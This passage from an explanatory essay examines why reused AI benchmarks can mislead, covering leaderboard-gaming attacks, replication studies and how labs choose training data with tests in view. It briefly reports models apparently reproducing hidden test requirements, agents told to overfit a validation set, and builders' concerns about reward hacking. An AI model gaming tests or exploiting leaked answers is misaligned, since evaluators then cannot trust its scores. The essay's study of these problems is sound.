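Blum and Hardt also built a version that needs no fixed step size. It updates the displayed score when a submission beats the previous best by more than one standard error of the item-by-item difference between the two. They strengthened their attack to target this version, but the bias was still no larger than the luckiest of *k* random answer sheets would produce. When they applied this version to 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition, the top of the ranking hardly changed.

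One proposed explanation for why reused tests sometimes stay reliable without any special algorithm is that researchers may react only when a model is clearly better than the previous best, which gives them roughly the same information as the Ladder algorithm would. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) tests a stricter version of the Ladder on AI research agents, giving them a single bit that means "improved" or "not improved".

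### How far noise can stretch a test

A team using the Ladder doesn't learn how good its unsuccessful versions were, which it may need to know. A mechanism that gives a useful answer to every question has to add noise, and the attack with 100 sheets shows why this works. A random sheet's score typically differs from chance by 1 or 2 points. If the mechanism adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 points, the attacker often reverses the wrong sheets, and the final vote scores about 53% instead of 60%. Honest users also get scores that are typically several points off.

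The error grows much more slowly with well-chosen noise than with exact scores. The table leaves out constants, and its last column gives the order of *k* at which the error reaches a fixed size.

| What the mechanism returns | Questions | Possible error | Questions it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | Fixed in advance | √(log *k*/*n*) | Exponential in *n* |
| Exact scores | Adaptive | √(*k*/*n*) | About *n* |
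| Scores with added noise | Adaptive | *k*^(1/4)/√*n* | About *n*² |
| Best score so far (the Ladder) | Adaptive | (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3) | Exponential in *n* |

No computationally efficient mechanism can accurately answer far more than *n*² arbitrary adaptive questions using a test of *n* items. Dwork and colleagues showed in 2014 how to answer exponentially many, but their method requires an impractical amount of computation and works only if the set of possible items is not too large.

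A result from November 2026 reduces the number of items needed for high accuracy. Earlier work, including *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015), showed that about √*k*/α² items are enough to answer *k* adaptive questions within an error of α. In *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved that about √*k*/α + 1/α² are enough, which nearly matches the known lower limit. They verified their results in the proof-checking language Lean. For 10,000 questions and an error of 1 point, the new result reduces the requirement from roughly a million items to roughly 20,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Using fresh items for every question would take about 100 million.

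Analysts who adapt only a few times can more simply divide the test into parts and use a new part after each round of decisions. When Liu and colleagues simulated an analysis with 400 initial questions and a final question that depended on the answers, splitting the data gave a lower error than adding noise.

All of the general mechanisms that reach *n*² questions use random noise. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, proved that randomness is necessary if the analyst has unlimited computing power. For every deterministic mechanism, some population and analyst will, with at least 90% probability, force an error of more than 10 points within about *n* log *n* questions. They obtained the proof with ChatGPT.

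The attack works because a mechanism without noise is predictable. The analyst works out how the mechanism would answer for every possible set of hidden items, then picks a question for which any acceptable answer rules out a constant fraction of those sets. After about *n* log *n* such questions, the analyst knows which items are in the test and can ask about a rule that is right on exactly those items. If the mechanism has *b* random bits, the analyst needs only about *b* more questions, so a small amount of randomness gives little protection.

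No real developer could carry out this attack, because the number of possible sets is astronomically large. Cohen and colleagues also prove that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, a deterministic mechanism can handle about *n*² questions from an analyst with limited computing power. The mechanism extracts a few random bits from the hidden items and stretches them with a pseudorandom generator. Their impossibility result is consistent with the guarantee for the Ladder, which is also deterministic, because the Ladder doesn't estimate the accuracy of every submission.

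### When many models can be the best

The Ladder releases little information because few submissions can set a clear record on a single score. But language-model benchmarks often report several scores, which users weight differently. Allouah and Duchi showed in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) that this can remove most of the Ladder's protection against misleading scores.

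In their set-up, each model has a profile of *d* losses between 0 and 1, one for each criterion, and lower is better. A user may choose any weights that are not negative and add up to 1. The benchmark then has to report the best weighted loss among all models submitted so far. Their smallest example has two criteria and three models, which arrive in order:

| Model | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss with equal weights | Loss if only B counts |
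|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With equal weights, the second model beats the first by 0.1, and the third does not beat the second. If only B counts, the third beats both of the others by at least 0.3. So each new model is the best so far under some weighting, by a margin of at least 0.1. With a single score between 0 and 1, at most 11 models in a row can each be the best so far by that margin. Allouah and Duchi call the maximum length of such a sequence the frontier capacity, and prove that it can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

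Whenever a submission becomes the best under the requested weights, the benchmark has to report its value, which contains information about the hidden items. The proof uses this to make the leaderboard answer any question about those items. An analyst can encode a question as a small shift in all of a submission's losses. The submission still wins under its own weights, so the reported value reveals the answer. A leaderboard with enough criteria is therefore about as hard to protect as a mechanism that answers any question.

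For a fixed accuracy and level of confidence, the number of items needed is

- of order log *k*, if the number of criteria is fixed
- of order √*k*, if the number of criteria is at least a constant times log *k*.

If the number of submissions rises from 10,000 to a million, log *k* increases by half while √*k* increases tenfold. Between these two rates, the penalty for reusing the test grows exponentially with the number of criteria. The theorem doesn't give a usable value for the constant, so a benchmark's organisers can't use it to work out how many criteria are too many. In a simulation with 2,000 items and 4,096 submissions, 36 criteria were enough for the analyst to learn the score of every random predictor submitted.

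The √*k* penalty remains even if the benchmark withholds the numbers and names only an approximately best model, because an analyst can submit models in pairs and recover the hidden value by binary search. Restricting the weights helps more. If users may compare models on only one criterion at a time, the penalty reaches √*k* only when the number of criteria is of order *k*, rather than log *k*. Allouah and Duchi also extend the Ladder to several criteria. Their Frontier Ladder keeps a profile only if it clearly improves the best value under some permitted weighting, and adds noise to what it keeps. Its penalty comes close to their lower bounds, so the penalty comes from the problem itself and not just from a weakness of existing leaderboards.

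They then attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks. For each benchmark, they chose two real models with complementary errors and built thousands of routers, rules that decide at random which of the two models answers each prompt. This reduces every item to a choice between two answers, even if the original question has many possible answers. It also takes very little compute, because the models' scores on each item are already recorded. The attacker submitted 2,048 entries for LiveBench and 32,768 for each of the others, received limited feedback, and combined the favourable routers by majority vote into a final router. As in the coin-toss attack, only the last submission depended on the feedback.

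The feedback came in two forms. Scalar feedback revealed a router's overall score only if that score set a new record. Pareto feedback revealed a router's full profile unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every criterion and better on one. A "false winner" is a final router that ranks first against the real models on the reused items but not on held-out ones.

| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused items | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
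|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | | 95.2% | 48.5% |

Each rate comes from 250 random divisions of the items, and no final router ranked first on the held-out items. On HELM Capabilities with Pareto feedback, the final router's average rank was 1.3 on the reused items and 5.7 on the held-out items. In an average trial on that benchmark, the attacker saw the profiles of about 1,018 random routers under Pareto feedback but only about two records under scalar feedback. Even so, scalar feedback produced false winners in about half of all trials. A record-only leaderboard without a minimum step is therefore not safe either, because luck can account for much of the best score among 32,768 random routers.

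Requiring a minimum improvement lowered the false-winner rate. When a router on HELM Capabilities had to lead by more than half a point under some weighting, the rate was 66.8% with Pareto feedback and 8.4% with scalar feedback. Larger margins reduced it further but also hid real improvements.

These experiments show that several scores can reveal much more than one. They don't show that developers overfit in this way, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has this problem. Their attacker submits thousands of random routers and takes a vote, which is not how a post-training team works. But a team usually gets more feedback than this attacker did. The calendar team can see every checkpoint's score in every category, including the failures, and use them all to decide what to train next. To find out how much this matters, Allouah and Duchi suggest tracing which comparisons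 guided later models and checking whether the gains persist on fresh items.

### Fresh items of the same kind

All of these guarantees concern the difference between a score on the hidden items and the average over the population they came from. They limit adaptive overfitting but don't address training on the test task. For the calendar team's model, a perfect mechanism would report 55%, which is right for short Python repairs. The team could use that mechanism to find the best data mix for such repairs without overfitting to the hidden items, and still learn nothing about how well the model diagnoses a failing web service.

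The guarantees also assume that the items are independent draws and that the analyst can't see them. Bug reports from the same library tend to be similar, so 500 of them may carry less information than 500 independent ones. Many benchmarks publish their questions, so developers can learn what is on the test without inferring it from the scores.

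## Why have heavily reused benchmarks held up better than the theory allows?

In theory, exact scores on a test can become badly misleading once developers have consulted it about as many times as it has items. CIFAR-10, an image-recognition test with 10,000 images, probably passed that point long ago. More than 15,000 papers report results on it, as Hardt notes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, and that count excludes unpublished trial runs. Yet when researchers built new tests to check CIFAR-10 and other popular benchmarks, they found that most of the measured progress was real. The most likely reasons are that developers don't behave like the attackers in the proofs and that their models make similar mistakes. These reasons apply to adaptive overfitting but offer little protection against training on the test task, which a developer can do more freely when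 choosing the training data.

### Fresh images and hidden scores

Recht and colleagues rebuilt two image-recognition tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by drawing 2,000 new pictures for the first and 10,000 for the second from the original sources. Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The better models, which were generally later, tended to lose less. If adaptive overfitting had caused the drops, later models should have lost more, because they came after more years of tuning on the original pictures.

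| Test | Model | Original pictures | New pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, an early neural network | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet | Best model on the original pictures | 82.9% | 72.2% |

The CIFAR-10 models in the table are 12.8 percentage points apart on the old test images and 22.4 on the new ones, while the ImageNet models are 26.4 and 28.2 points apart. Part of this increase is a ceiling effect, since a harder test leaves strong models more room to differ. Recht and colleagues got a better fit on a probit scale, which corrects for this by converting percentages into positions on a normal curve. On that scale, the CIFAR-10 difference is the same on both tests, and the ImageNet difference is about 6% smaller on the new one. The gains therefore carried over almost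 in full, and the wider gaps in percentage points are not evidence that they grew.

Recht and colleagues attributed the drops in accuracy mainly to harder pictures. They assembled three new ImageNet tests from one pool of candidate pictures. The tests differed in how readily crowd workers had matched the pictures to their labels. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original in the test that best matched ImageNet's own pictures, 3.2 points below in a second, and 2.1 points above in the test with the most readily matched pictures. They also acknowledged that their evidence could not rule out an effect of reuse, because the ranking of the models and the differences between them would look the same if reuse had caused an equal drop in every model's accuracy.

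Kaggle competitions avoid this difficulty because the company normally splits each hidden test at random. Competitors see their scores on the public part during the competition, and the private part decides the winner. Both parts are equally hard on average, so a consistently higher public score suggests adaptive overfitting. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference was usually within 2 points and was negative about as often as positive. Five competitions had larger differences, but one had not split its test randomly and the others had small or unrepresentative tests, including one with only 90 public items and another with data from just seven people.

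Roelofs and colleagues also examined the top tenth of submissions separately, because the best submissions are the most likely to have fitted the public part. In the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions, these public scores overstated private scores by at most about 1 point. The competition with the largest gap had almost 60,000 items in its public part, too many for chance alone to explain a consistent difference of this size, so mild overfitting probably occurred there. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later review of the site's history, also reports that public and private scores generally move together.

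Individual competitors have overfitted. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a team in a particle-physics competition that adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public ranking but finished eighth. Kaggle competitors, however, know that the private part of the test data will decide the result, so they gain little from an inflated public score. Kaggle also limits how often they can resubmit, as Blum and Hardt noted. A company that publishes a benchmark score is usually not tested on private data afterwards, so it may keep any advantage it gained by luck. Overfitting is therefore probably somewhat less common on Kaggle than on an ordinary benchmark.

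Language tests have shown the same pattern. In *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Miller (2022) examined the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), in which a model answers questions about Wikipedia passages. Developers had used it for more than five years, and the best scores had risen from around 50 to over 95 out of 100. Miller built a new test set with the original question-writing procedure, tested models from the public leaderboard on it, and found no evidence of adaptive overfitting. He then built three more sets from other kinds of text. Scores on these fell substantially, but by similar amounts for a broad range of models, so the ranking often stayed the same.

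### Fresh problems for language models

The record for large language models is more mixed. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a new counterpart to GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Human writers composed its 1,205 problems without help from a language model. In one check, people shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In another, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones, so the new set was probably no harder.

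Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Models in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every size, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. A score near 70% on 1,205 problems has a standard error of 1.3 points, so a difference of a point or two could easily be chance, but 8 points is well beyond it. Even the overfitted models had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower but still solved more than half of the new problems.

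Contamination seems to explain part of the loss. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8k's test problems tended to lose more, which suggests that some had seen those problems in training. But Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, a model trained with reinforcement learning, was among the most overfitted even though it gave the test text a relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have collected training data resembling the benchmark, or chosen checkpoints by their benchmark scores.

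Neither checkpoint selection nor training on similar problems easily explains an 8-point gap between GSM8k and GSM1k. GSM8k's test has roughly 1,300 problems, so even the best of 256 equally good checkpoints with independent errors would gain only about 3.6 points from luck. Training on similar problems should also raise GSM1k scores, unless the training data closely resembled particular GSM8k problems. These causes may have combined, and the study couldn't separate them without access to the training data.

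*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a more recent check of coding agents, used altered tasks instead of new ones. It compared two models on 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and on versions of those tasks with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are larger than any on GSM1k but harder to interpret, because the changes may have made the tasks more difficult. The models may also have seen test material. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, an automatic judge found that Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated what appeared to be hidden test requirements, absent from its instructions, on 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor did so on one.

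### Why reuse did so little damage

Developers may respond only to clear improvements, much as the Ladder algorithm does. Recht and colleagues considered this explanation and another, that ordinary training methods can produce only a limited range of models, and found little evidence to favour either. Developers rarely record which results changed their plans, so it is hard to check how they respond to scores.

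Having many possible answers may also limit overfitting. A developer who learns that a model has misclassified an ImageNet picture still doesn't know which of the other 999 classes is right, and Feldman and Hardt proved that more classes reduce the worst possible overfitting. But CIFAR-10 has held up too, with only ten classes. And 40 of the Kaggle competitions used AUC, a measure normally applied to yes-or-no predictions, and most of these showed no clear overfitting either. So a large number of classes can't be the main explanation for all these results.

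Similarity between models has stronger support. If 20 versions of a model succeed and fail on nearly the same items, a lucky set of items raises all their scores together and gives none of them much of an advantage. Suppose the versions are equally accurate, and let *d* be the share of items on which any two of them get different results. The difference between two versions' scores then has a variance of *d*/*n*, half of it from each version, so the luck that can separate a version from the rest has

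standard deviation = √(*d*/(2*n*))

If each version solves 60% of 500 items and their errors are independent, two versions disagree on 48% of the items (*d* = 48%), and the formula gives the familiar 2.2 points. If they disagree on only 10%, it gives √(0.10/1,000) = 0.010, or 1.0 point. For 20 versions κ is 1.87, so the best one scores about 1.87 × 1.0 = 1.9 points too high, compared with 4.1 points when errors are independent.

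Image models tend to get the same pictures right and wrong, which lets one test set reliably measure more of them. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the pictures, while independent errors would have given 62%. A standard calculation guarantees that ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures can measure the accuracy of about 257,000 models to within 1 percentage point, with 95% confidence, if developers fix the models in advance. Accounting for the observed similarity quadruples that number. Models produced by an automatic search for network designs on CIFAR-10 agreed on 97.5% of the pictures, but they were about 97% accurate, so independent errors would still have given about 94%.

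This protection may be weaker for language models because their results can vary from run to run, as Hochlehnert and colleagues found. Two nearly identical checkpoints can disagree on many items unless developers average several runs of each.

### Passing a recipe through a few words

Another explanation is that developers learn very little from all their test scores. After hundreds of experiments, the winning recipe may still consist of a few familiar choices, such as the type of network, the learning rate and the training schedule. In 2021, Arora and Zhang proposed measuring overfitting by the length of the message needed to describe a model to an expert who knows the field but has learned nothing from reuse of the test. Short messages can describe only a limited number of models, so the counting argument behind the Ladder's guarantee also applies here.

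Bertran, Roth and Wu tested this idea with AI agents in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, because an agent, unlike a person, can start again without any memory of earlier work. All their agents used Anthropic's model Claude Opus. The experiment has three steps:

1. An explorer repeatedly edits a training script, trains a model, and receives its score on a validation set that the explorer can't see.
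2. Whenever the explorer sets a new record, a second agent reads its notes and compresses the strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
3. A fresh agent, the reproducer, trains a model using only that prompt, some starter code and the training data. It has no access to the validation set or to the explorer's code and notes.

Anything the explorer learned from the validation scores can reach the reproducer only through the prompt. The researchers used eight datasets, covering income prediction from census records, synthetic gene data, sentiment classification, CIFAR-10, ImageNet, image generation, human preferences between chatbot replies, and language modelling. At both prompt lengths, reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's validation result or beat it for 38 of 41 record-setting strategies. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.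 When the researchers left the strategy blank, the reproducers did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the prompts carried useful information. For language modelling, the researchers also tried shorter prompts. Sixteen tokens were enough, but performance dropped sharply at eight because the prompt no longer had room for the batch size and two details of the network.

The researchers also ran explorers that received only one bit after each attempt, "improved" or "not improved", instead of a score. On unseen data from all eight datasets, these explorers did as well as or slightly better than those that saw full scores. They evidently didn't need exact scores to find good strategies, which fits the idea that responding to clear improvements is enough for progress.

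One-bit feedback also gives a guarantee. If *N* different histories could have led to a given record, the validation score at that record is within

margin = √(ln(2*N*/δ)/(2*n*))

of the true accuracy, except with probability δ. Bertran, Roth and Wu allowed 50 attempts and seven records, and divided a total risk of 5% equally among the records, so δ = 0.05/7. The first attempt always sets a record, so *N* = 1 there, and with 5,000 validation items the margin is 2.4 points. The seventh record could fall in about 14 million different patterns among the attempts, yet the margin only rises to 4.7 points. A sharper calculation for classification tasks gave margins of about 0.6 to 2.5 points. The actual differences between validation and unseen data were between 0.0 and 1.9 points.

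On a benchmark of 500 questions, the same formula gives a margin of 7.5 points for the first record and 14.9 for the seventh. The bound for prompts is much weaker because it allows for every string of tokens. A 32-token prompt drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and tested on 5,000 items has a margin of about 20 points. The evidence from short prompts therefore depends more on the reproducers' success than on the bound.

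If the explanation is right, gains that come from the particular validation items should disappear when one agent can pass only a short prompt to the other. To test this, the researchers gave explorers the validation data and told them to maximise validation performance by any means. For some tasks they also shrank the validation set, to 200 pictures for CIFAR-10. The explorers began training on the validation items. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. Reproducers with prompts of up to 128 tokens failed to match the explorer at all 38, and at six of the other 64.

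The test therefore detects blatant overfitting, but the experiment gives less evidence about subtle cases. When explorers train on validation items, this is closer to contamination than to choosing among versions by score. In the ordinary runs, luck could also have raised scores only slightly. For a CIFAR-10 model with 94% accuracy, the standard error on 5,000 pictures is 0.3 points, so even the best of 200 equally good, independent versions would gain less than a point. A reproducer could score 4.7 points below such a model and still count as a success, a wide margin compared with the differences at the top of many leaderboards.

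Another problem is that the validation and unseen images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both came from the standard evaluation sets. If years of research had fitted common recipes to those sets, agents that knew the recipes would score higher on both halves, and comparing them would not reveal the overfitting. Bertran, Roth and Wu discuss a related risk, that the agents' model had memorised parts of the validation data during pretraining, and recommend repeating the work with datasets collected afterwards.

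### When developers choose the training data

In the essay accompanying his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), Hardt argues that benchmarks worked because they ranked models reliably, even though the scores rarely held up elsewhere. For example, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset as large as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era network designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

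Hardt thinks this success depended on an important condition that language models no longer meet. Designers of image models competed using the same training pictures, but nobody comparing language models knows or controls what each was trained on. He warns that "A worse model may have simply crammed better for the test." Leaked test questions can distort comparisons even more. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had the highest average score of four pretrained models across 20 benchmarks, but the lowest once the researchers gave no credit for questions that a model had reproduced from memory.

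Developers of training environments have still more freedom, because they choose or write the tasks themselves. The image, Kaggle and agent studies didn't measure the effect of this freedom, since their training data was largely fixed. How it affects the four explanations therefore has to be inferred, and the answer differs for the two kinds of hidden overfitting.

These explanations should still partly apply to adaptive overfitting in post-training. Versions that start from the same pretrained model will share many errors, although versions trained on different tasks may disagree more than image models trained on the same pictures. The small size of the tests is a bigger concern, because the most reassuring results come from tests with thousands of items, while SWE-bench Verified has 500 and AIME'24 has 30.

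The explanations offer almost no protection against training on the test task. "Train on tasks like benchmark X" is only six words long. A reproducer that knew the benchmark could follow this instruction much as the calendar team did and end up with the same narrow improvement in short Python repairs. The recipe would pass the compression test, and one-bit feedback would show the gain as an obvious improvement. A short description is evidence that a recipe doesn't depend on particular test items, but the recipe may still be narrowly aimed at one kind of task.

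Similarity doesn't help here either, since two models that agree on 85% of items can still differ in accuracy by 15 points. Even a perfect fresh replication would miss the problem if its items were of the same kind as the old ones. Miller's additional question sets are closer to the right check because they use different kinds of text. The SQuAD models mostly kept their order on those sets, but SQuAD came with its own training questions, so the model developers had a common starting point. If each team had collected its own training questions, some from text close to Wikipedia and others from a wider range, the models' order on Wikipedia passages might not have predicted their order on other text well.

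## Do developers build environments and data mixes with known tests in view?

Developers who publish their recipes openly choose training data with known benchmarks in view. The most detailed recipes come from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory. Its researchers pick data mixes by benchmark scores and write some training tasks to match particular tests, but they also hold out other tests as a check. The evidence about the large companies is weaker because their recipes are secret, so it comes mainly from interviews with people who build or use environments and from a dispute over a public leaderboard. This evidence doesn't settle whether Sutskever was right that this practice could explain why models do better on tests than in real work.

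### Development scores in Tülu 3

For *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) released the data, code and full recipe they used to post-train Meta's Llama 3.1 models. They listed the skills they wanted to improve and chose two groups of benchmarks: a development group, which they consulted throughout, and an unseen group, whose scores they did not look at while building the models. Comparing results on the two groups would let them see how far their choices of data, algorithms and settings had overfitted to the development group.

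| Skill | Development | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU, PopQA, TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro, GPQA |
| Reasoning | BigBench-Hard, DROP | AGIEval English |
| Mathematics | MATH, GSM8K | DeepMind Mathematics |
| Coding | HumanEval, HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench |
| Instructions and chat | IFEval, AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval-OOD, HREF |
| Safety | Average of six tests | None |

The team used development scores to adjust the data mix. To decide how much mathematics to include, it trained specialist mathematics models, treated their scores as an upper bound, and adjusted the general mix to bring the resulting model's scores closer to that bound. It left out some published datasets, including mathematical ones, because they added no benefit in early experiments or had restrictive licences. In the final mix for supervised fine-tuning, about 334,000 of 939,000 prompts were mathematical.

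Some of the training tasks follow one benchmark closely. IFEval tests whether a model obeys 25 types of constraint that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. Lambert and colleagues wrote 33 example instructions covering all 25 types and had OpenAI's GPT-4o generate 29,980 new instructions with responses. For later stages, they added constraints from the same list to another 65,530 prompts.

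In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the team trained on datasets named after GSM8K, MATH and IFEval. The smallest model gained 3.3 points on GSM8K, 1.7 on MATH and 1.3 on IFEval, while its other nine development scores changed by between −1.7 and +1.0 points. The researchers said openly that they were preparing the model for the kinds of task in the tests. They had removed training prompts that overlapped with their test questions, so they were not knowingly training on the answers.

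### Which scores decided what in Olmo 3

A year later, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) described how the institute trained a complete model, from pretraining onwards. It gave more detail about how many alternatives the developers compared and which scores they used. The table includes midtraining, when the developers continue training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset before fine-tuning.

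| Decision | Alternatives compared | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining mix | About five small models for each source of data, in each of three rounds | Predicted average on a development suite |
| Mathematics data for midtraining | 25 sources, in 80 test runs | Benchmark gains; five sources kept |
| Whole midtraining mix | Five rounds of candidates | Development scores, before and after a quick fine-tuning |
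| Fine-tuning mix for the reasoning model | A base mix and seven variations | Nine benchmarks |
| Prompts for preference tuning | Nine hand-made mixes and a near-uniform one | Measured performance |
| Final checkpoint | Runs with different settings and starting points | Average score, length of answers and "vibe tests" |

The team chose the pretraining mix automatically. They trained small models on different mixes, fitted a statistical model to predict each benchmark result from the mix's proportions, and searched for the proportions with the best predicted average. When they changed the development suite to emphasise question answering, mathematics or coding, the search produced a different mix that favoured the chosen skill. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe an implicit form of training on the test task that works in this way, although here the researchers were aware of it and reported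 it.

Ettinger and colleagues write that they aimed their data at broad skills such as coding rather than at single benchmarks, and they grouped the benchmarks by skill. But they describe one dataset, TinyMATH, as targeted at the MATH benchmark. To build it, they generated 100 problems similar to each of the benchmark's 7,500 training problems, then added solutions and written discussions. In a test run that mixed this data equally with web text, the model gained 13.2 points on MATH and 13.9 on GSM8K, so the benefit extended beyond MATH.

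Using a broad suite also kept the developers from choosing a mix for its mathematics scores alone. A mix heavy in mathematics, code and worked reasoning scored 60.8 on the mathematics group, compared with 57.3 for the balanced mix they chose. On questions that require a written answer, however, it scored 65.9, compared with 73.1 for the balanced mix. If either mix had weakened a skill that no benchmark in the suite measured, the loss would not have counted against it.

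Averaging over many benchmarks also reduces the effect of luck on the choice of mix. If twelve scores each had an independent standard error of 1.5 points, their average would have a standard error of 1.5/√12 ≈ 0.43 points, and the top scorer among ten equally good mixes would score about 0.7 points too high. However, averaging doesn't stop a team from preferring the mix with the most material like the twelve tests.

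During preference tuning, the researchers deliberately limited the length of answers because the people trying out the models almost always preferred shorter ones. They accepted lower scores on mathematics tests such as AIME and MATH as a result. They also tried candidate checkpoints on their own questions to catch faults that the benchmarks might miss.

The Olmo team had difficulty keeping tests unseen. It held back BigBench-Hard and three other benchmarks while developing the base model. But BigBench-Hard was also in the post-training suite, which the team used to check candidate midtraining mixes after a quick fine-tuning, so it may have indirectly influenced the choice of mix. The team acknowledges that its held-out suite of long-document tests also partly overlapped with the development suite. For instruction following, it developed on IFEval and kept IFBench as the unseen test. GPQA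 and AGIEval, which the Tülu team had kept unseen in 2024, were in the Olmo team's regular post-training suite a year later, so a test held out by one project may already be familiar to the next project at the same institute.

### Growing training tasks from a benchmark

*BenchEvolver* (2026), by researchers at Berkeley and Tsinghua University, describes a more direct route from benchmark to environment. Its method turns problems that models already solve into harder ones. The researchers applied it to LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive-programming problems:

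1. A model rewrites the solution to an existing problem so that the old approach no longer works.
2. It derives a new problem statement and tests from the rewritten program.
3. Other programs, written from the statement alone, check that the statement, solution and tests agree.
4. The system keeps the problem if the model to be trained fails it more often than the original but still solves it sometimes.

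The researchers began with 880 LiveCodeBench problems released before January 2025. They applied the method to those that gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, solved in all five attempts. The model wrote 586 new problems from 404 of these. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning on the old problems, the new ones, or both. They tested it on 80 hard problems from a later release of LiveCodeBench, 96 easy problems from the related benchmark LiveCodeBench-Pro, and 35 problems that a different model had made by the same method.

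| Training problems | Later LiveCodeBench, hard | LiveCodeBench-Pro, easy | Problems made by another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 64.6% | 30.5% |
| Original | 45.1% | 70.8% | 33.7% |
| New | 47.6% | 71.8% | 38.2% |
| Both | 48.7% | 72.9% | 37.3% |

These figures probably overstate the gains. For each test and training set, the researchers report the checkpoint that did best on that test, averaged over two runs, which adds some luck to the trained models' scores but not to the untrained model's. The comparison between training sets is fairer because each had this advantage. Still, the combined set's 3.6-point lead over the original problems on the later LiveCodeBench amounts to about three problems out of 80.

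All three tests consist of competitive-programming problems, so they measure performance on fresh problems of much the same kind. They can't show how much of the gain would carry over to maintaining a company's software. However, training tasks derived from a benchmark can cover a wider range of algorithms than the benchmark itself. In a separate review of 100 families of problems, expert programmers counted 19 categories of algorithm in the originals and 30 in the new versions.

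### What people who build environments report

For a study published in early 2026, Barber and Denain gathered comments from 18 people at environment start-ups, smaller AI developers and leading laboratories, nine in calls and nine in writing. Their first example of an environment is a code repository with a bug to fix and tests to pass, which they compare to SWE-bench Verified. One start-up founder had seen coding environments move beyond that simple pattern towards the full set of tools that programmers use, including software for tracking a team's work. This suggests that the benchmark's format was once common in training, but that builders have been moving away from it.

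Barber and Denain also point to public bounties from Prime Intellect, a company that runs a hub for sharing environments. The company has offered to pay for environments based on prominent benchmarks, textbook questions or AI research tasks. These offers are better evidence than an anonymous recollection because anyone can read them. But they don't show that a particular developer trained on the resulting environments, since developers also use environments for testing. Testing may be the less common use, as one start-up employee estimated that requests for training environments outnumber requests for benchmarks by ten or twenty to one.

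One interviewee thought the people probably best at building environments are "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used." Good benchmarks and good environments need realistic tasks and graders that are hard to cheat, so the same people may well be skilled at making both. If they do make both, though, their ideas about what a task should look like may shape the training data as well as the test.

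Start-ups sell some environments to several developers at once. A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, and two founders said that exclusive rights cost four or five times as much as a shared licence. A seller with more than five customers therefore earns more by sharing. When competing developers train on the same tasks, their models may all improve at the same narrow kind of work. Shared tasks would distort the ranking among those developers less than tasks sold to only one of them, but could make the whole group look more capable than it is.

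None of the people Barber and Denain quote described a lab asking for tasks that would raise a particular score. Their comments on quality were mostly about preventing reward hacking, setting the right difficulty and keeping standards high as production grows. The interviews make Sutskever's account plausible but don't confirm it.

### Private testing and the Llama 4 dispute

The best-known accusation concerns Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena and then Arena. Visitors type a question, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes, and developers can test unreleased models there privately.

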